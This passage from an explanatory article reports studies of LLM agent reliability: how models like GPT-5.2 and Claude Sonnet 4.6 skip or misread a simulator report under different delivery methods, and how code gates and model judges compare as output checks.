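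The researchers either had code paste the report into the conversation or gave the agent a table of contents, from which it had to open the parts it wanted. The second method is a common way to keep long tool results out of a model's context window. With the table of contents, GPT-5.4 never opened the report in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%. The GPT models usually answered from the second file instead, which they had defined themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about 10% of runs.

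One question asks for the acidity (pH) of water after adding sulphuric acid. The report gives the right answer, 2.751, and the second file gives 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750, another of the options. Both files were accurate, so the error came from the model. GPT-5.2 made this kind of mistake in 26 of the 35 runs in which cutting off digits would give a wrong option, and Sonnet in 1 of 35.

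To find where each run went wrong, Zhang and colleagues reran all 11,007 simulator calls the agents had made. Wherever they could compare a rerun with the stored report, the two were identical or differed only in the order of lines. They then searched the simulator's output and everything the agent had received for the right value, to determine without using a model judge whether the agent had computed the value, seen it and answered with it. The search can mistake a matching number on another line for the right one, but its labels agreed with a human reading in 52 of 58 runs.

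### The three stages in numbers

The three answers combine into a formula:

```
accuracy = p × s × c + u

p = share of runs in which the agent computed the right value
s = share of those in which it also saw the value
c = share of those in which it also answered with the value
u = share of all runs that were right without the agent seeing the value
```

For GPT-5.2 with the report in the conversation, p was 65.0%, s was 96.6% and c was 95.3%. With the table of contents, they were 62.5%, 90.7% and 82.4%. In 1,000 runs, that works out as follows:

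| Runs in which GPT-5.2 | Report in the conversation | Table of contents |
|---|---|---|
| computed the right value | 650 | 625 |
| also saw it | 628 | 567 |
| also answered with it | 598 | 467 |

With the table of contents, 131 fewer runs end in a right answer based on the right value than when the report is in the conversation. The biggest difference is at the last stage, where the agent sees the right value but still answers wrongly in 100 runs, compared with 30. Better simulator inputs would help little, because the agent computes the right value almost as often as it does with the report in the conversation.

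The stage rates cover only the 137 questions with numeric answers, but the overall accuracy of 58.0% with the table of contents covers all 158, so subtracting 46.7% (the 467 runs) from 58.0% would not give u. On the numeric questions alone, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points while the product p × s × c fell by 13.1. An increase in right answers reached without seeing the value must therefore have offset about 1.7 points of the drop.

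These runs differ in their simulations as well as in how the agent received the report. To isolate the effect of delivery, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 numeric questions. They continued from that point three times with the report in the conversation and three times with the table of contents. GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the report (71.2%) and 243 of 393 with the table of contents (61.8%). The simulation was the same in both, so the 9.4-point loss came from how the report was delivered.

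### Naming the authoritative file

Telling the agent to round correctly didn't help. GPT-5.2 still chose the shortened number in 17 of 25 such cases. Telling the agent that the report was the authoritative source, and not to answer from its own files, worked much better. GPT-5.2 then opened the report in every run, and when it saw the right value, it gave that value as its answer 98.8% of the time. Its overall accuracy returned to about the level it had reached when the report was in the conversation. GPT-5.1 improved too but stayed about five points below that level.

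Pasting the report into the conversation whenever it was short enough worked about as well and needed no instruction. Both remedies still rely on the model to copy the number correctly. If a system always needs the same value, code can take it from the report instead.

An audit should measure more than accuracy, because comparing scores alone would have missed GPT-5.4's misreadings. Across all runs, the model scored about the same with both kinds of delivery because it computed the right value more often with the table of contents, which offset the misreadings. Naming the report then raised its accuracy by about eight points.

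How much this habit matters depends on the task. In a version of the test without answer options, GPT-5.4 skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions, but this made little difference because the grading allowed small deviations. The models are older than the best of December 2026. They also ran without extended reasoning, and using it might reduce the errors.

### What gates and model judges each contribute

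Once an audit has found leaks, the builder has to decide which checks to add. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) measured gates and model judges separately. They built five versions of an agent from the same parts, adding or removing a planner, gates and judges, and logged which check rejected each output and what happened next. Gates, which need no model call, rejected 24 outputs and led to eight corrections. Judges rejected three and led to one.

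This very small study covered 47 runs on five questions with one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A "correction" means the agent gave a different answer on its next attempt and the checks accepted it, so the new answer could still be wrong. Judges also had fewer chances to reject answers, because only one of the five versions included them and they saw only what the gates had passed. About a third of rejections led to a correction, for gates and judges alike.

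The version with gates and no planner answered eight of ten attempts correctly and declined the other two. The two versions without checks answered none, and all their runs hit a limit on steps or text. But the versions with gates also had code that stopped the agent from repeating the same action, and that code alone may have prevented much of the failure. Afoud and Wu acknowledge they can't separate the two effects.

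Adding a planner to the version with gates lowered the number of correct attempts from eight to one. The figure of one is doubtful, because Afoud and Wu report that the second attempt at each question exactly repeated the first, which would make the total even.

In one example of planning going wrong, the question asks for the son of the navigator who explored the east coast of a certain continent for England. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. The planner split the question into four lookups, each building on the one before. The second returned the wrong person, and the third used that result and arrived at James Cook. Each answer had the right form and appeared in a retrieved text, so it passed its own check. No check compared the answers with each other or with the original question. Afoud and Wu had left that check for later work, so the experiment doesn't show that planning is harmful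 when the plan as a whole is checked.

Judges may be more useful with stronger models. In informal trials with larger models, agents finished more often but sometimes gave fluent answers that the evidence didn't support, and only the judge rejected those answers.

Requiring a model judge's approval can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *DFAH-Bench* tested a banking agent that completed 121 of 260 tasks with simple structural checks alone. When a model judge also had to approve each change, the agent completed 81 of 263 tasks with one judge and 70 of 263 with another. Part of the drop came from the setup, which blocked any request that was too long to send to the judge. The completion counts also don't measure how many wrong actions the judges prevented.

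A judge can be useful even if it is left out of the finished product. In the *VReAct* experiment, a judge rejected an answer that contained only a placeholder, which all seven answer gates had let through. Three lines of code were enough to add a gate for that mistake. Afoud and Wu recommend running a judge during development, writing a gate for each mistake it keeps finding, and using the judge in operation only for errors of meaning that code can't test.
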